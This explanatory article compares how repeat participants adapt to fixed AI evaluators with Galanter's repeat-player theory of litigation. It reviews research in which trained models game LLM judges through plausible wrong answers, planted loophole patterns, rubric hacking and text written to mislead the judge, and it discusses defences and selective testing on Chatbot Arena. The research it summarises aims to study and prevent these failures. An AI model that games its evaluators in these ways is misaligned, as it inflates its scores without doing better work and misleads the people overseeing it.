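# How Repeat Participants Adapt to a Fixed AI Evaluator, and Who Gains

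## Repeat players, one-shot players and fixed evaluators

AI systems now grade essays, rank web pages, screen job applications and compare the answers of other AI systems. Many of these evaluators are large language models (LLMs), which are programs trained on text. An LLM that reads submissions and returns a score or verdict is called an *LLM judge*. An AI evaluator often behaves in much the same way for months, because its owner runs the same software with the same instructions on every submission. While this lasts, it is a *fixed evaluator*, and people can adapt to it. People who submit repeatedly have more chances to adapt than people who submit once, so they may gain more.

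A foundation that gives small grants might have a language model score every application from 1 to 10. A neighbourhood theatre applies once, for a new roof. It scores a 6, is refused, and does not apply again. A consulting firm files sixty applications a year for its clients. After about a year, its staff notice that applications score higher with a budget table on the first page than with one at the end, and that long histories of the organisation do not raise the score. They write the next sixty applications accordingly. The theatre could have moved its own budget table in five minutes, but it had no way of knowing that this would help.

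The firm would have learned less from a panel of human readers. Readers disagree with each other, get tired and leave, so what the firm learns about one may not hold for the next. When a single model scores everything, whatever raised the score in March will probably raise it in June, for every client. A language model's scores vary somewhat from run to run, but the average score for a given text should stay about the same until the owner changes the model or its instructions.

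### Galanter's distinction

Legal scholars have described the same asymmetry in the courts. In his 1974 essay *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, the American law professor Marc Galanter divided the parties to lawsuits by how often they go to court. "One-shotters", such as a spouse in a divorce, the victim of a car accident or a criminal defendant, do so only occasionally. "Repeat players", such as an insurance company, a prosecutor or a finance company, take part in many similar cases over time. Galanter treated the two as ends of a continuum. He also narrowed the repeat player to an ideal type, a party that has litigated before and expects to do so again, has little at stake in any one case, and has the resources to pursue its long-run interests. Going to court often is not enough to gain the advantages of a repeat player, since the most common repeat player of all, he noted, was the "alcoholic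 derelict", who enjoyed few of them.

He listed nine of them:

1. Repeat players have advance intelligence. Having done it before, they can structure the next transaction and build a record. It is the repeat player who writes the form contract.
2. They develop expertise, have specialists at hand, and face low start-up costs for any one case.
3. They can form helpful informal relations with the people who staff the courts.
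4. They have a bargaining reputation to protect, which makes their threats and refusals credible.
5. They can play the odds, accepting a total loss in some cases to gain more over a long series. A one-shotter with a great deal at stake tends to guard against the worst outcome.
6. They can lobby over the rules.
7. They can also play for rules in litigation itself, by settling the cases likely to set a bad precedent and fighting the ones likely to set a good one.
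8. They can tell which rules will take effect in practice and which will remain symbolic.
9. They can spend what it takes to make favourable rules take effect.

Galanter's best illustration comes from a 1966 study by Stewart Macaulay of lawsuits between American carmakers and their dealers. A dealer's lawyer usually had no background in arguing the relevant statute, the Good Faith Act. The manufacturer's lawyers faced a series of such suits, so they could refine one basic brief from case to case. They could also change the company's record-keeping to prepare for the next suit. The manufacturer could afford to spend $40,000 of lawyers' time on a case it might have settled for $10,000, because it wanted guidelines for the future.

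Some of these advantages disappear when software makes the decision. There are no clerks to befriend, and the model does not bargain, so a reputation for toughness is worth nothing. Repeat players also can't shape precedent while the evaluator stays fixed, because one score does not change how the model scores later submissions, though they can still lobby the model's owner. Advance intelligence, low start-up costs and playing the odds carry over almost unchanged, and they are probably worth more against a fixed evaluator than in front of many different judges.

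Galanter called his essay speculative, and it leaves a difficulty that recurs in every later study, which is that repeat players also tend to be rich. He insisted that being rich and being a repeat player are not the same, because a wealthy criminal defendant is still a one-shotter. But Charles Epp observed in *The Two Motifs of "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead"* that the essay closely ties the claim that parties with more resources fare better to the claim that they do so because they are more likely to be repeat players. A win rate alone cannot separate the effect of wealth from the effect of repeat play.

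### How repetition pays against an AI evaluator

Repetition can pay in three ways, and they depend on different features of the evaluator.

One is learning from feedback. *Feedback* is whatever a participant learns from a submission: a score, a rank, comments, or only acceptance or rejection. Each piece reveals a little about what the evaluator tests or rewards, which is called *information leakage*. The noisier the scores, the more submissions it takes to learn something. Suppose the consulting firm's scores vary from one application to the next with a standard deviation of 1 point, and an early budget table adds half a point. If the firm sends *n* applications with the early table and *n* without it, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/*n*). For a half-point effect to be at least two standard errors from zero, *n* has to be at least 32, or 64 applications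 in all. The firm would take about thirteen months to send that many at sixty a year, while a theatre that applied once a year would take 64 years.

The firm may need only a handful of attempts if the foundation lets applicants resubmit the same text with only the table moved, because most of the variation between applications then cancels out. It needs considerably more if the foundation returns only a yes or a no, because the firm can then detect a half-point rise only when it changes the decision. The evaluator also has to stay fixed for the whole thirteen months, or what the firm learns will be out of date before anyone can use it.

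Another way is *best-of-N selection*, which means producing N versions, having the evaluator score them all, and using only the one that scores highest. It requires no understanding of the evaluator. Every score contains some luck, so the highest-scoring of many versions will tend to beat a single version of the same quality. The advantage goes to whoever can make many attempts in a single round, which is often but not always the participant with the longest history. A newcomer with money can do this on the first day, if the evaluator's owner allows several attempts or sells access to a copy.

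The remaining way is to spread the cost of learning. Say that studying an evaluator costs *C* once, and that the knowledge then gains *g* on each submission. Over *n* submissions the study pays when

*n* × *g* > *C*,

so the break-even point is *C*/*g* submissions. Take 40 hours of study and a gain worth 2 hours per submission (both figures are illustrative). The study breaks even at 20 submissions.

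| Participant | Submissions | Total gain | Gain minus 40 hours of study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theatre that applies once | 1 | 2 hours | −38 hours |
| Applicant at break-even | 20 | 40 hours | 0 |
| Consulting firm, one year | 60 | 120 hours | 80 hours |
| Coach with 500 clients, one submission each | 500 | 1,000 hours | 960 hours |

The condition also implies that a one-shot player should study if *g* exceeds *C* on a single submission. This can happen when one success is worth more than 40 hours of effort, as a job or a university place may well be. But the player has no feedback of their own to study and has to rely on what others have found out.

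### Intermediaries

The coach in the last row is an *intermediary*, meaning a coach, agency or software tool that learns an evaluator's habits and sells that knowledge to one-shot players. The coach's forty hours, spread over 500 clients, come to 4.8 minutes per client. Each client gains the equivalent of 2 hours, so any price equivalent to between 4.8 minutes and 2 hours leaves both sides better off. If the coach charges the equivalent of half an hour, the client is an hour and a half better off.

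One-shot players apply too rarely to make studying the evaluator themselves worthwhile, but they can pay for advice from someone with more experience. If the foundation has a fixed number of grants to give, a client's gain is another applicant's loss. The disadvantage then falls on applicants who don't pay for advice, rather than on occasional applicants as a group.

The best evidence that this happens comes from arbitration, the private settling of disputes outside court. In *Arbitration Nation*, Chandrasekher and Horton (2019) studied 40,775 cases that consumers, employees and medical patients filed with four American providers between 2010 and 2016. Businesses that frequently arbitrate did better than other businesses, as critics of arbitration had long said. But law firms that frequently arbitrate for plaintiffs also did well, and in a variety of settings nothing affected win rates as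 dramatically as whether the plaintiff had hired lawyers with arbitration experience. Chandrasekher and Horton therefore proposed a bounty for winning in arbitration, to attract more skilled plaintiffs' lawyers. However, lawyers choose their cases, and if experienced firms turn down weak claims, some of their success comes from having stronger cases.

Galanter had already asked whether lawyers, who are repeat players too, reduce the advantage that repeat players have over one-shotters. He thought that specialists for one-shotters should close the gap in expertise and bring some economies of scale, but that they could not match a repeat player's power to structure the transaction, play the odds across many cases and shape the rules. Their incentives could also differ from the client's. A specialist who handles hundreds of small claims may lose money by preparing any one of them thoroughly,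 and lawyers as a group have an interest in keeping the law complicated enough that people need them.

Much of this should apply to a coach who sells knowledge of an AI evaluator. The coach earns most from advice that fits all 500 clients with little adjustment, and would lose business if the foundation published what its model rewards. Frequent changes to the evaluator, however, may do the coach little harm. Suppose the foundation replaces its model every year. An applicant with ten submissions a year now gains only 20 hours from 40 hours of study, while the coach can still spread each new 40 hours of study across 500 clients. On these figures, frequent replacement leads moderately frequent applicants to stop doing their own research but leaves the coach in business.

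### Gaming, improvement and who gained

The higher scores may or may not be deserved. Suppose the firm learns that the foundation's model gives better scores to projects with measurable results. It can scatter the word "measurable" through the application, or it can work with the theatre to count last year's audiences and set a target for next year. Either may raise the score. The first is *gaming*, which raises the score without raising the quality it is meant to measure, and the second is *improvement*, which raises the score by raising that quality. The same feedback prompts both, and nobody could tell them apart from the scores alone.

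People can game evaluators because evaluators work from proxies. *The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) describes a series of moves and countermoves in which an algorithm estimates some quality that is hard to measure, people change their behaviour to get better treatment, and their changes can prompt corrections to the algorithm. A fixed evaluator is one whose owner has not yet made those corrections. Formal models of strategic adaptation start from the same interaction.

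The amount of harm depends on the proxy. In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, Cofone and Strandburg ask how closely a proxy is tied to the factors that should decide the outcome, how easily people can alter it, and whether altering it leads to mistaken decisions. They conclude that blanket claims that disclosure will lead to gaming are overblown. The budget table shows why the last question matters. Its position is easy to alter and has little to do with a project's merit, but if every applicant moved the table to the first page, all would gain about the same half point and the ranking would hardly change. Mistakes arise when only some applicants know that the position matters, because a weaker project can then overtake a stronger one. Telling everyone would then repair the ranking, while secrecy would protect the advantage of the applicants who had worked it out.

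Evidence that an evaluator can be gamed is easy to mistake for evidence of who gains from gaming it. To test whether an evaluator can be gamed, a researcher changes something in submissions that doesn't affect their quality and checks whether the scores go up. Such an experiment can be quick and convincing, but it doesn't show whether anyone makes the change in practice, or whether those who do are repeat players, clients of a coach or newcomers who read about the trick online. To find out who gained, a researcher needs real participants' results, a record of how often each took part, and preferably an independent measure of quality.

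Such data are scarce. Researchers have them for arbitration partly because the law requires disclosure. Colvin (2011), in *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration*, could examine 3,945 employment cases because California requires arbitration providers to file reports. Even good outcome data may not show why repeat players win. Chandrasekher and Horton studied this question in another paper, using 4,570 consumer awards. According to the abstract, posted by the consumer group Public Citizen, the repeat-player edge fitted lasting company characteristics better than experience in arbitration. A company that arbitrates often might, for example, have a better legal department. Similarly, if an AI evaluator's most frequent users get the highest scores, they may have learned how it scores, or they may have been better from the start. Following the same participants over time, with some outside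 check on quality, would help distinguish the two explanations.

The American Arbitration Association now offers an AI Arbitrator for two-party commercial and construction disputes. It works from documents alone, and both parties must opt in. Under the association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the software drafts an award, and a human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite it before issuing it. With the related *Resolution Simulator*, a business or its lawyers can upload material for both sides without the other party's involvement and get a non-binding simulated decision, with no human arbitrator. The law firm Dechert, in *Arbitration Could AI Decide Your Next Dispute* on the legal site Mondaq, already advises parties to organise their submissions for "AI readability" and suggests the Simulator for trial runs. It is unknown whether repeat parties do better. The results on the association's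 *AI Arbitrator* page cover only cost (savings of 35–45%) and time (20–25% faster), and its rules keep cases and awards confidential.

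## Models trained against an AI judge

Reinforcement learning against an AI judge is about the most extreme form of repeat play. A language model in training can submit 76,800 answers to the same judge in about five hours, compared with sixty applications a year for the consulting firm in the grant example. Each batch of scores changes what the model writes next.

Developers train against an LLM judge when they have no cheaper way to check the answers. A program can compare a sum with an answer key, but it can't tell whether a piece of medical advice is complete. Researchers call the model in training the *policy*. The judge is usually frozen, meaning that nobody changes it during the run. A typical training step goes like this:

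1. The policy writes several answers, often eight, to each question in a batch.
2. The judge reads each question and answer and returns a score.
3. The training algorithm compares each answer's score with the average for the same question. It then adjusts the policy so that answers like the above-average ones become more likely, and answers like the below-average ones less likely.
4. The adjusted policy answers the next batch, and the cycle repeats for hundreds of steps.

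A *false positive* (a wrong answer that the judge accepts) earns the same reward as a right answer. The algorithm reinforces both, so the same process produces gaming and improvement. Gaming does not require the policy to model the judge's behavior.

The developer usually controls both the policy and the judge, so successful gaming hurts the developer, who gets a model with higher scores but no better answers. The policy also doesn't compete with one-shot players for a prize. These experiments can therefore show how much repetition it takes to game a fixed judge, but not who would gain from it or at whose expense.

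The early measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large scoring model in place of human raters, trained smaller models to imitate it, and optimised language models against the imitations. As optimisation continued, the scores given by the large model rose and then fell, while those given by the imitations kept rising, a pattern known as *reward-model overoptimization*. Optimising against larger imitations gave better results.

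### Higher pass rates without better answers

In some recent experiments with LLM judges, true performance does not improve even at first. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small open model, Qwen3-4B, answer grade-school maths problems and judge its own answers. Training then made accepted answers more likely and rejected answers less likely. Zhou measured true accuracy with an answer key that neither the policy nor the judge had access to. After two rounds of training, the judge's pass rate on 1,319 test problems had risen from 0.716 to 0.938, while true accuracy had gone from 0.209 to 0.202.

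The new errors were arithmetically wrong but cleanly set out, and they were shorter on average than the old ones, so they did not rely on tricks of length or layout. When Zhou repeated the training with the answer key as the reward, the judge's pass rate did not inflate and accuracy rose by about 0.03, so using the judge as the reward caused the inflation.

Accuracy was so low because Zhou had told the model to answer without extended reasoning. This was deliberate, and it matters for how far the result carries. If *a* is the policy's accuracy, *f* the share of wrong answers that pass and *m* the share of right answers that fail, then

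pass rate − accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *f* − *a* × *m*,

which can never exceed 1 − *a*. A policy that is right 20% of the time has up to 0.8 to gain from false positives, and the measured gap was 0.735. With normal reasoning switched on, accuracy was 0.836 before training and the gap after it only 0.086. On a factual benchmark where the model was right 89% of the time, no gap opened. If the same holds for human participants, those whose work is weakest have the most to gain from gaming.

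Gaming was not inevitable either. With a model from another family, Gemma-3-12B, three of five runs showed clear inflation and two showed none.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (October 2026), Wang found the same pattern with judges that were separate from the policy. Wang trained two small policies against eight judges in 12 pairings. Average accuracy on held-out problems did not rise by more than 0.04 in any pairing, though the judge's acceptance of the same answers rose wherever Wang logged it. In the worst case, acceptance rose from 0.62 to 1.00 while accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.02. A typical accepted error was a fluent solution in which every step was right except the last, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31. With true correctness as the reward, the larger policy gained 0.054 in accuracy. The smaller one showed no detectable gain even then, so its lack of progress was not entirely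 due to the judge.

### How many tries it takes

A weakness in the judge helps the policy only if the policy happens to produce an answer that exploits it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured how often that has to happen. They took 14 kinds of answer that contain no mathematical work but that some judges mark as correct. Their policy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, wrote such answers on its own in only 19 of 174,760 responses. The researchers therefore mixed examples into a short round of preparatory training, at rates between 0.3% and 4% per kind. They then ran reinforcement learning for 300 steps of 32 questions with 8 answers each, or 76,800 answers.

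They predicted the outcome from a quantity they call *exposure*. At 256 answers per step,

exposure = 256 × (share of answers that show the pattern) × (share of those that the judge accepts).

A pattern that makes up 4% of answers and passes 60% of the time has an exposure of about 6 accepted answers per step. In the main experiment, 12 of the 33 runs with planted patterns ended in exploitation, which the study defines as a sustained rise of at least five percentage points in wrong, accepted answers of one kind. In all 12, the first pattern to spread was the one with the highest exposure. The pattern the judge accepted at the highest rate was the first to spread in only 6.

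Before exploitation set in, the judge had accepted between 234 and 804 answers with the winning pattern. The time this took was roughly inversely proportional to the pattern's exposure. In an unplanted run against a judge known to be vulnerable, such answers appeared 5 times in 76,800, and the policy never exploited the judge.

Difficulty also mattered, since all 12 cases occurred on hard questions. The algorithm scales each reward by how unusual it is within its group of eight answers, so an accepted answer counts for more when most of the others fail. A loophole is therefore most rewarding on questions where honest attempts seldom succeed. If the judge accepts a fraction *q* of answers, each accepted answer has a weight of √(7(1 − *q*)/(8*q*)). Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of answers to hard questions and about two thirds of answers to easy ones, which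 gives weights of roughly 1.9 and 0.7.

These figures suggest why someone with a few tries would miss such a weakness. Of the patterns that policies exploited in the main runs, the least exposed produced 1.92 accepted answers per 256, or 0.75%. A participant with the same habits and three submissions would have a 2.2% chance of getting any accepted. At the natural rate of 19 in 174,760, collecting 234 accepted answers would take more than two million attempts, even if the judge accepted every one.

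The counts don't apply directly to people, because training changes the policy gradually, while a person who notices that an odd submission passed can deliberately test the idea on the next attempt. But the person must first write an odd submission, and an honest applicant has little reason to.

Planting also resembles what an intermediary does. Lyu and colleagues compared three planted runs with three unplanted ones against the same judge, and exploitation followed in all the planted runs and none of the unplanted ones. In six later runs they planted only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the training examples, and exploitation followed every time. A few dozen planted examples were enough to produce exploitation that had not emerged in 76,800 unaided attempts. This is only an analogy to coaching, but it fits the idea that knowledge of an evaluator takes much more effort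 to find than to pass on.

Another kind of weakness takes far fewer attempts to exploit. In Wang's experiments, the judges already accepted many of the policy's ordinary mistakes, so the policy did not have to find a strange answer. When the smaller policy began training against one of the weakest judges, about 78% of its answers were wrong, and the judge accepted about 45% of wrong answers. More than a third of the policy's answers were therefore rewarded errors from the first step. At 64 answers per step, the false-positive rate rose halfway from its starting value to 100% after about 1,200 answers. Against the best judge, the larger policy took about 5,800 answers to reach that point, and three of the smaller policy's four runs ended before reaching it.

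A one-shot player may benefit from such an error by luck, but they can't tell from a single acceptance whether the answer was right or the judge was wrong, so they learn nothing they can use or sell.

The largest count comes from *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which studied *reasoning judges*, models that write out their reasoning before they give a score. The team used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference judge, trained smaller judges to imitate it, and then trained policies against the smaller judges. When the small judges scored without reasoning, the policies came to get near-perfect marks from them but falling marks from the reference judge. When the small judges reasoned first, the reference judge's marks rose too, so the training appeared to have succeeded.

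The best-studied policy had stopped doing the tasks and instead produced text that misled the judge into giving high marks. Liu and colleagues found this strategy throughout the 100 outputs they inspected, and the strategy also scored well on a public benchmark with a different judge. Scores climbed slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply, so the policies probably needed that long to find an effective strategy. At 1,024 or more answers per step, this amounts to at least 700,000 scored answers.

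| Experiment | Weakness | Scored answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou | Plausible wrong answers | 1,024 in the whole run |
| Wang, weakest judges | Plausible wrong answers | About 1,200 to 1,350 |
| Wang, best judge, larger policy | Plausible wrong answers | About 5,800 |
| Lyu and colleagues, planted | Answers with no mathematical work | Up to 76,800, of which 234–804 accepted examples of the winning pattern |
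| Lyu and colleagues, unplanted | Answers with no mathematical work | Not exploited in 76,800 |
| Liu and colleagues | Text that misleads a reasoning judge | At least 700,000 |

The studies measure different events, so the table gives orders of magnitude only.

One way to get around a limit on submissions is to practise on an imitation of the judge. The policies in the reasoning-judge study never trained against gpt-oss-120b itself. They trained against small judges that had learned from its written reasoning, and what worked on those judges also worked on gpt-oss-120b. Policies trained against judges that had not learned from its reasoning did not score well with it.

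The other way is best-of-N selection, which needs no training. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and submitted the one its judge scored highest. The gap between the share of submissions the judge passed and the share that worked grew from 0.20 with one program per problem to 0.588 with 16, while the share that worked rose only from 0.27 to 0.29. Sixteen programs were enough to widen the gap this much because the judge's scores were available before the final choice. An applicant who learns the result only after submitting can't select this way.

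Each additional try gains less from the judge's errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that when someone picks the highest-scoring of *K* candidates, random error inflates the winner's score by at most σ√(2 ln *K*) on average, where σ measures the spread of the judge's errors. This is 1.5σ for 3 candidates, 2.4σ for 16 and 4.7σ for 76,800. The bound assumes that large errors stay as rare as they were at the start. Reinforcement learning can break this assumption because it changes which candidates the model writes.

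### Stronger judges, panels and critics

Wang's pairings ended with less gaming when, before training, the judge had been better at scoring right answers above wrong ones (a rank correlation of −0.69). The gap in ability between judge and policy had a weaker correlation with gaming (−0.30), which could have been zero, though 12 pairings were too few to separate the two explanations formally. Judge size alone is a poor guide to gaming across model families. Among judges with seven or eight billion parameters, the false-positive rate ended up 37% of the way to its maximum for Qwen, 67% for Llama and 85% for OLMo.

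Agreement with a trusted judge on a fixed test set can mislead too. In the study of reasoning judges, a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the reference judge slightly more than a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning did. Policies trained against the larger judge still scored poorly with the reference judge. Using larger judges without reasoning delayed this outcome but did not prevent it.

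Detailed marking criteria can also be gamed. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and science questions, using a judge that marked each answer against specific criteria. They then asced three leading models to check the criteria that the judge newly marked as met. With a weak judge, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

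Even the strong judge could only apply the criteria it had, which mostly rewarded completeness. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise. Judges that used the criteria preferred the trained model, while judges without them preferred the original.

Zhou tested whether a panel of judges would reject answers that exploit one judge's quirks. The panel had judges from three model families and accepted an answer only if all three did. After a policy was trained against the Qwen judge alone, the panel still passed 65% of its wrong answers on average and 55% in the panel's best run. In that run, all three judges passed 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if they had erred independently. Of the 255 answers that newly passed all three judges, 117 were to questions on which no judge had accepted the policy's earlier answer.

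Using the panel as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers that passed from 41% to 73%. The policy also fooled a larger judge that had played no part in the training more often than before, because it had moved towards errors that the judges shared.

Afrin and Shihab explain why adding judges soon stops helping. If *J* judges have errors of equal variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

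σ² × (1/*J* + (*J* − 1)ρ/*J*).

With a correlation of 0.5, three judges reduce the variance to 0.67σ², and a hundred judges only to 0.505σ². Disagreement among the judges can't reveal the error they share. If every judge overrates the same feature by the same amount, their scores look just as they would if the answers were that much better. Detecting this error requires an outside measure of quality.

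Another option is to add a critic. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a policy on maths problems against a weaker frozen judge. In one version, a second player, run by the same policy, argued against each solution before the judge decided. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the correct answers were used as the reward, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. More usefully, accuracy then held up with the critic, but declined without it as training went on. But the critic was a repeat player too. In early experiments its critiques grew longer and longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but also kept out some useful criticism.

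Owners can also fix weaknesses as they find them. Lyu and colleagues simulated this by blocking one pattern with a rule. In the two runs where they blocked the pattern that had won before, a different pattern took over, with a delay of only 10 steps (2,560 answers) in one run and 20 steps (5,120 answers) in the other. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly describes diminishing returns from retraining a reward model on fresh human feedback.

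The engineer Wahi (2026) argues in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* for mechanical checks that an LLM judge can't overrule. In one of Wahi's prototypes, an automated search for better judging instructions deleted the scoring rubric. The software then gave everything the middle score, which happened to be closer to the reference scores, so the search adopted the empty rubric as an improvement. A check that the rubric still existed would have caught the deletion. Wahi's evidence comes from small test suites in working systems, without repeated runs, so it shows that the problem can occur but is weaker evidence of how well the checks work.

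### Commit-first judging

The most effective defence in these studies changes the order in which the judge works. Zhou first told the judge to solve each problem independently and then assess the candidate answer, which it could already see. After training, 71.9% of wrong answers still passed. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own final answer before comparing it with the candidate answer, and to accept the candidate only if the two matched. The share of wrong answers that passed fell to 1.2%. The comparison used the same judge, questions and candidate answers, but it covered only 128 questions.

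A judge that solves a problem independently accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% here. A rate of 71.9% means that the judge's supposedly independent solution relied heavily on the answer it had just read. Zhou also trained a policy against a judge that solved each problem without seeing the candidate answer. That judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. This prevented gaming, but the policy's accuracy stayed about the same.

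Few developers seem to use commit-first judging. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, examined the default judge configurations that developers copy as starting templates, 27 in all, from eight widely used evaluation frameworks. Three were for subjective tasks, where committing to an answer has no clear meaning. None of the other 24 used commit-first judging. Nine had the judge reason step by step but showed it the candidate answer from the start, the version that had let 71.9% of wrong answers through. Gozel traced all nine to a single prompt through a copied typing error. Developers often modify the templates, so the audit does not show what they actually run.

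Gozel then tested the defence on small programming tasks. One model wrote 96 candidate programs per run, in twelve rounds of eight, and each new round built on the two best programs from the previous one. Half of the score came from tests that the search could use and half from an LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.8. A candidate counted as gamed if it scored at least 0.8 but failed a hidden set of tests. On two of the four tasks, the model wrote correct programs from the start, so there was nothing to gain from gaming the score.

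| Task | Gamed candidates, default judge | Gamed candidates, commit-first |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 |
| Reading durations from text | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 |

On the first task, the default judge had found the faulty line in a program, described what it did and cited it as a reason for full marks. Commit-first judging eliminated this problem. On the second task, it made the results worse. Both runs with the default judge had ended with correct programs, but under commit-first judging the judge's own solution wrongly accepted malformed input, and candidates scored well by making the same mistake. In one run, the final programs passed 66.7% of the hidden tests, the same share as the judge's own solution, while the evaluator's score was 0.99.

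Zhou had seen the same dependence on competence. In the coding experiment, committing first reduced the gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for a judge with eight billion parameters, but raised it from 0.588 to 0.637 for one with 1.7 billion.

Gozel proposes a quick test of a judge before relying on it, which is to have it solve the task a few times and check its answers. Claude Opus 4.8 failed the duration task in all three attempts, which is consistent with the bad result on that task. It solved the interval task in only one of three attempts, so the clean result there may have been partly luck, since the judge commits to a single solution per run. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, solved the interval task all three times and, as a default judge, let through only 4 gamed candidates out of 96. The test is promising, but there were too few tasks and attempts to prove that it works. Gozel,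 who is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, may also have a commercial interest in it.

Commit-first judging also needs an answer that the judge can match against its own. Maths problems and programs that can be run against tests have such answers, but exam essays, job applications and papers under AI review do not. Two excellent essays on the same question may have hardly a sentence in common. Zhou suggests that a judge could instead commit to marking criteria in advance, but leaves this for future work.

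## AI developers on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people compare AI models. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site's operators turn the votes into a ranking that the AI industry and the press follow closely. The evaluators are people rather than an AI, but the Arena is relevant here because researchers have directly measured how unequally developers shared repeat access to it. A related test, ArenaHard, uses an LLM judge instead of human voters.

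*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence. It combines records of about 2 million votes, or "battles", on 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. The data suggest that the voters change less than one might expect. About 7% of the questions asked in December 2024 were repeated word for word in January 2025. The mix of questions drifts over longer periods (questions in Russian rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024), but a developer who knew what voters asked last month would know a good deal about what they ask this month.

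Chatbot Arena opened in May 2023 with academic backing. Its operators later renamed it LMArena, and then Arena. By June 2026, its paid evaluation service had annualized revenue of $100 million, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

### From votes to scores

A simple average of wins would flatter models that happened to meet weak opponents. The Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of paired contests. It gives each model *i* a strength π*ᵢ*, such that

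probability that *i* beats *j* = π*ᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*).

The software calculates the model strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to points. On the usual scale, a model with a 400-point lead has ten-to-one odds of winning. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time, and a 10-point lead about 51.4%.

The method can rank two models that have never been compared directly. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, it ranks A above C. But the ranking is reliable only if the votes are a fair sample of how each model performs, and they aren't if a developer tests several versions and publishes only the best result.

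### Private testing before Llama 4

The Arena lets developers enter unreleased models under code names. Visitors vote on them as usual, and the operators privately give the developer the score. The developer can then release that version, release a different one, or withdraw the model, in which case the public never sees the score.

To find out which developers were testing private variants, Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 random battles between January and March 2025. They asked the unnamed models who had made them, and attributed a model to a company when it answered consistently. They counted 27 private variants from Meta, all in the run-up to the release of its Llama 4 models, 10 from Google, one from the start-up Reka, and none from academic labs. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's separate leaderboard for models that read images, for a total of 43.

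Models can be wrong about who made them, so the counts are approximate. The three months also included Meta's big launch, and a different quarter might have put another company on top. The researchers think they may have undercounted companies that were between launches.

Meta's public Llama 4 entry caused a separate dispute because it was an experimental version, customised to appeal to human voters, that differed from the one people could download. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the Arena's operators wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised. They added the downloadable version to the Arena and promised to update their policies.

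Singh and colleagues suspect that other companies had been testing several variants at once for some time. A Google model took first place on November 14, 2024, an OpenAI model displaced it on November 20, and a new Google model retook the lead the next day. A week is too short to develop a new model, so the timing is consistent with parallel private testing, but Google might also have had two models ready.

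### The best of 27 equal variants

Suppose a company tests 27 equally good variants and publishes the highest score. Each score is the variant's true strength plus a random error, which depends on who happened to vote and what they asked. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the chance that all 27 are below *x* standard deviations is Φ(*x*)²⁷, where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a single error is below *x*. This equals one half at *x* = 1.95, so the published score has an even chance of being at least 1.95 standard deviations too high. On average, it is 2.00 standard deviations too high.

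The size of a standard deviation in points depends on the number of votes. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, resampled 4,676 real Arena battles, in which the median model had 163 votes. With 163 votes each, the best of 27 variants would gain 45 points from luck, which implies a standard deviation of about 22.5 points. Random error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes. For 3,464 votes, the median for a model at launch, Messing projected a gain of 10 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 5. The other rows of the table apply the same two standard deviations to different numbers of variants.

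| Equal variants tested | Expected luck of the best one, in standard deviations | In points, 163 votes each | In points, 3,464 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 13 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 19 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 35 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 45 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 51 | 11 |

In a reply to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Arena's operators estimated almost the same gain, around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues had published much larger and less consistent numbers from a simulation, about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. The operators' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that these numbers depended on a spread the researchers had chosen and mixed luck with real differences between variants. The objection looks right as far as luck is concerned, since two estimates from real votes agree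 on roughly 10 points.

Singh and colleagues also ran a live test. Many of them work at Cohere, an AI company with models on the Arena. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B under different code names, without telling the operators. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other companies' models or versions ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

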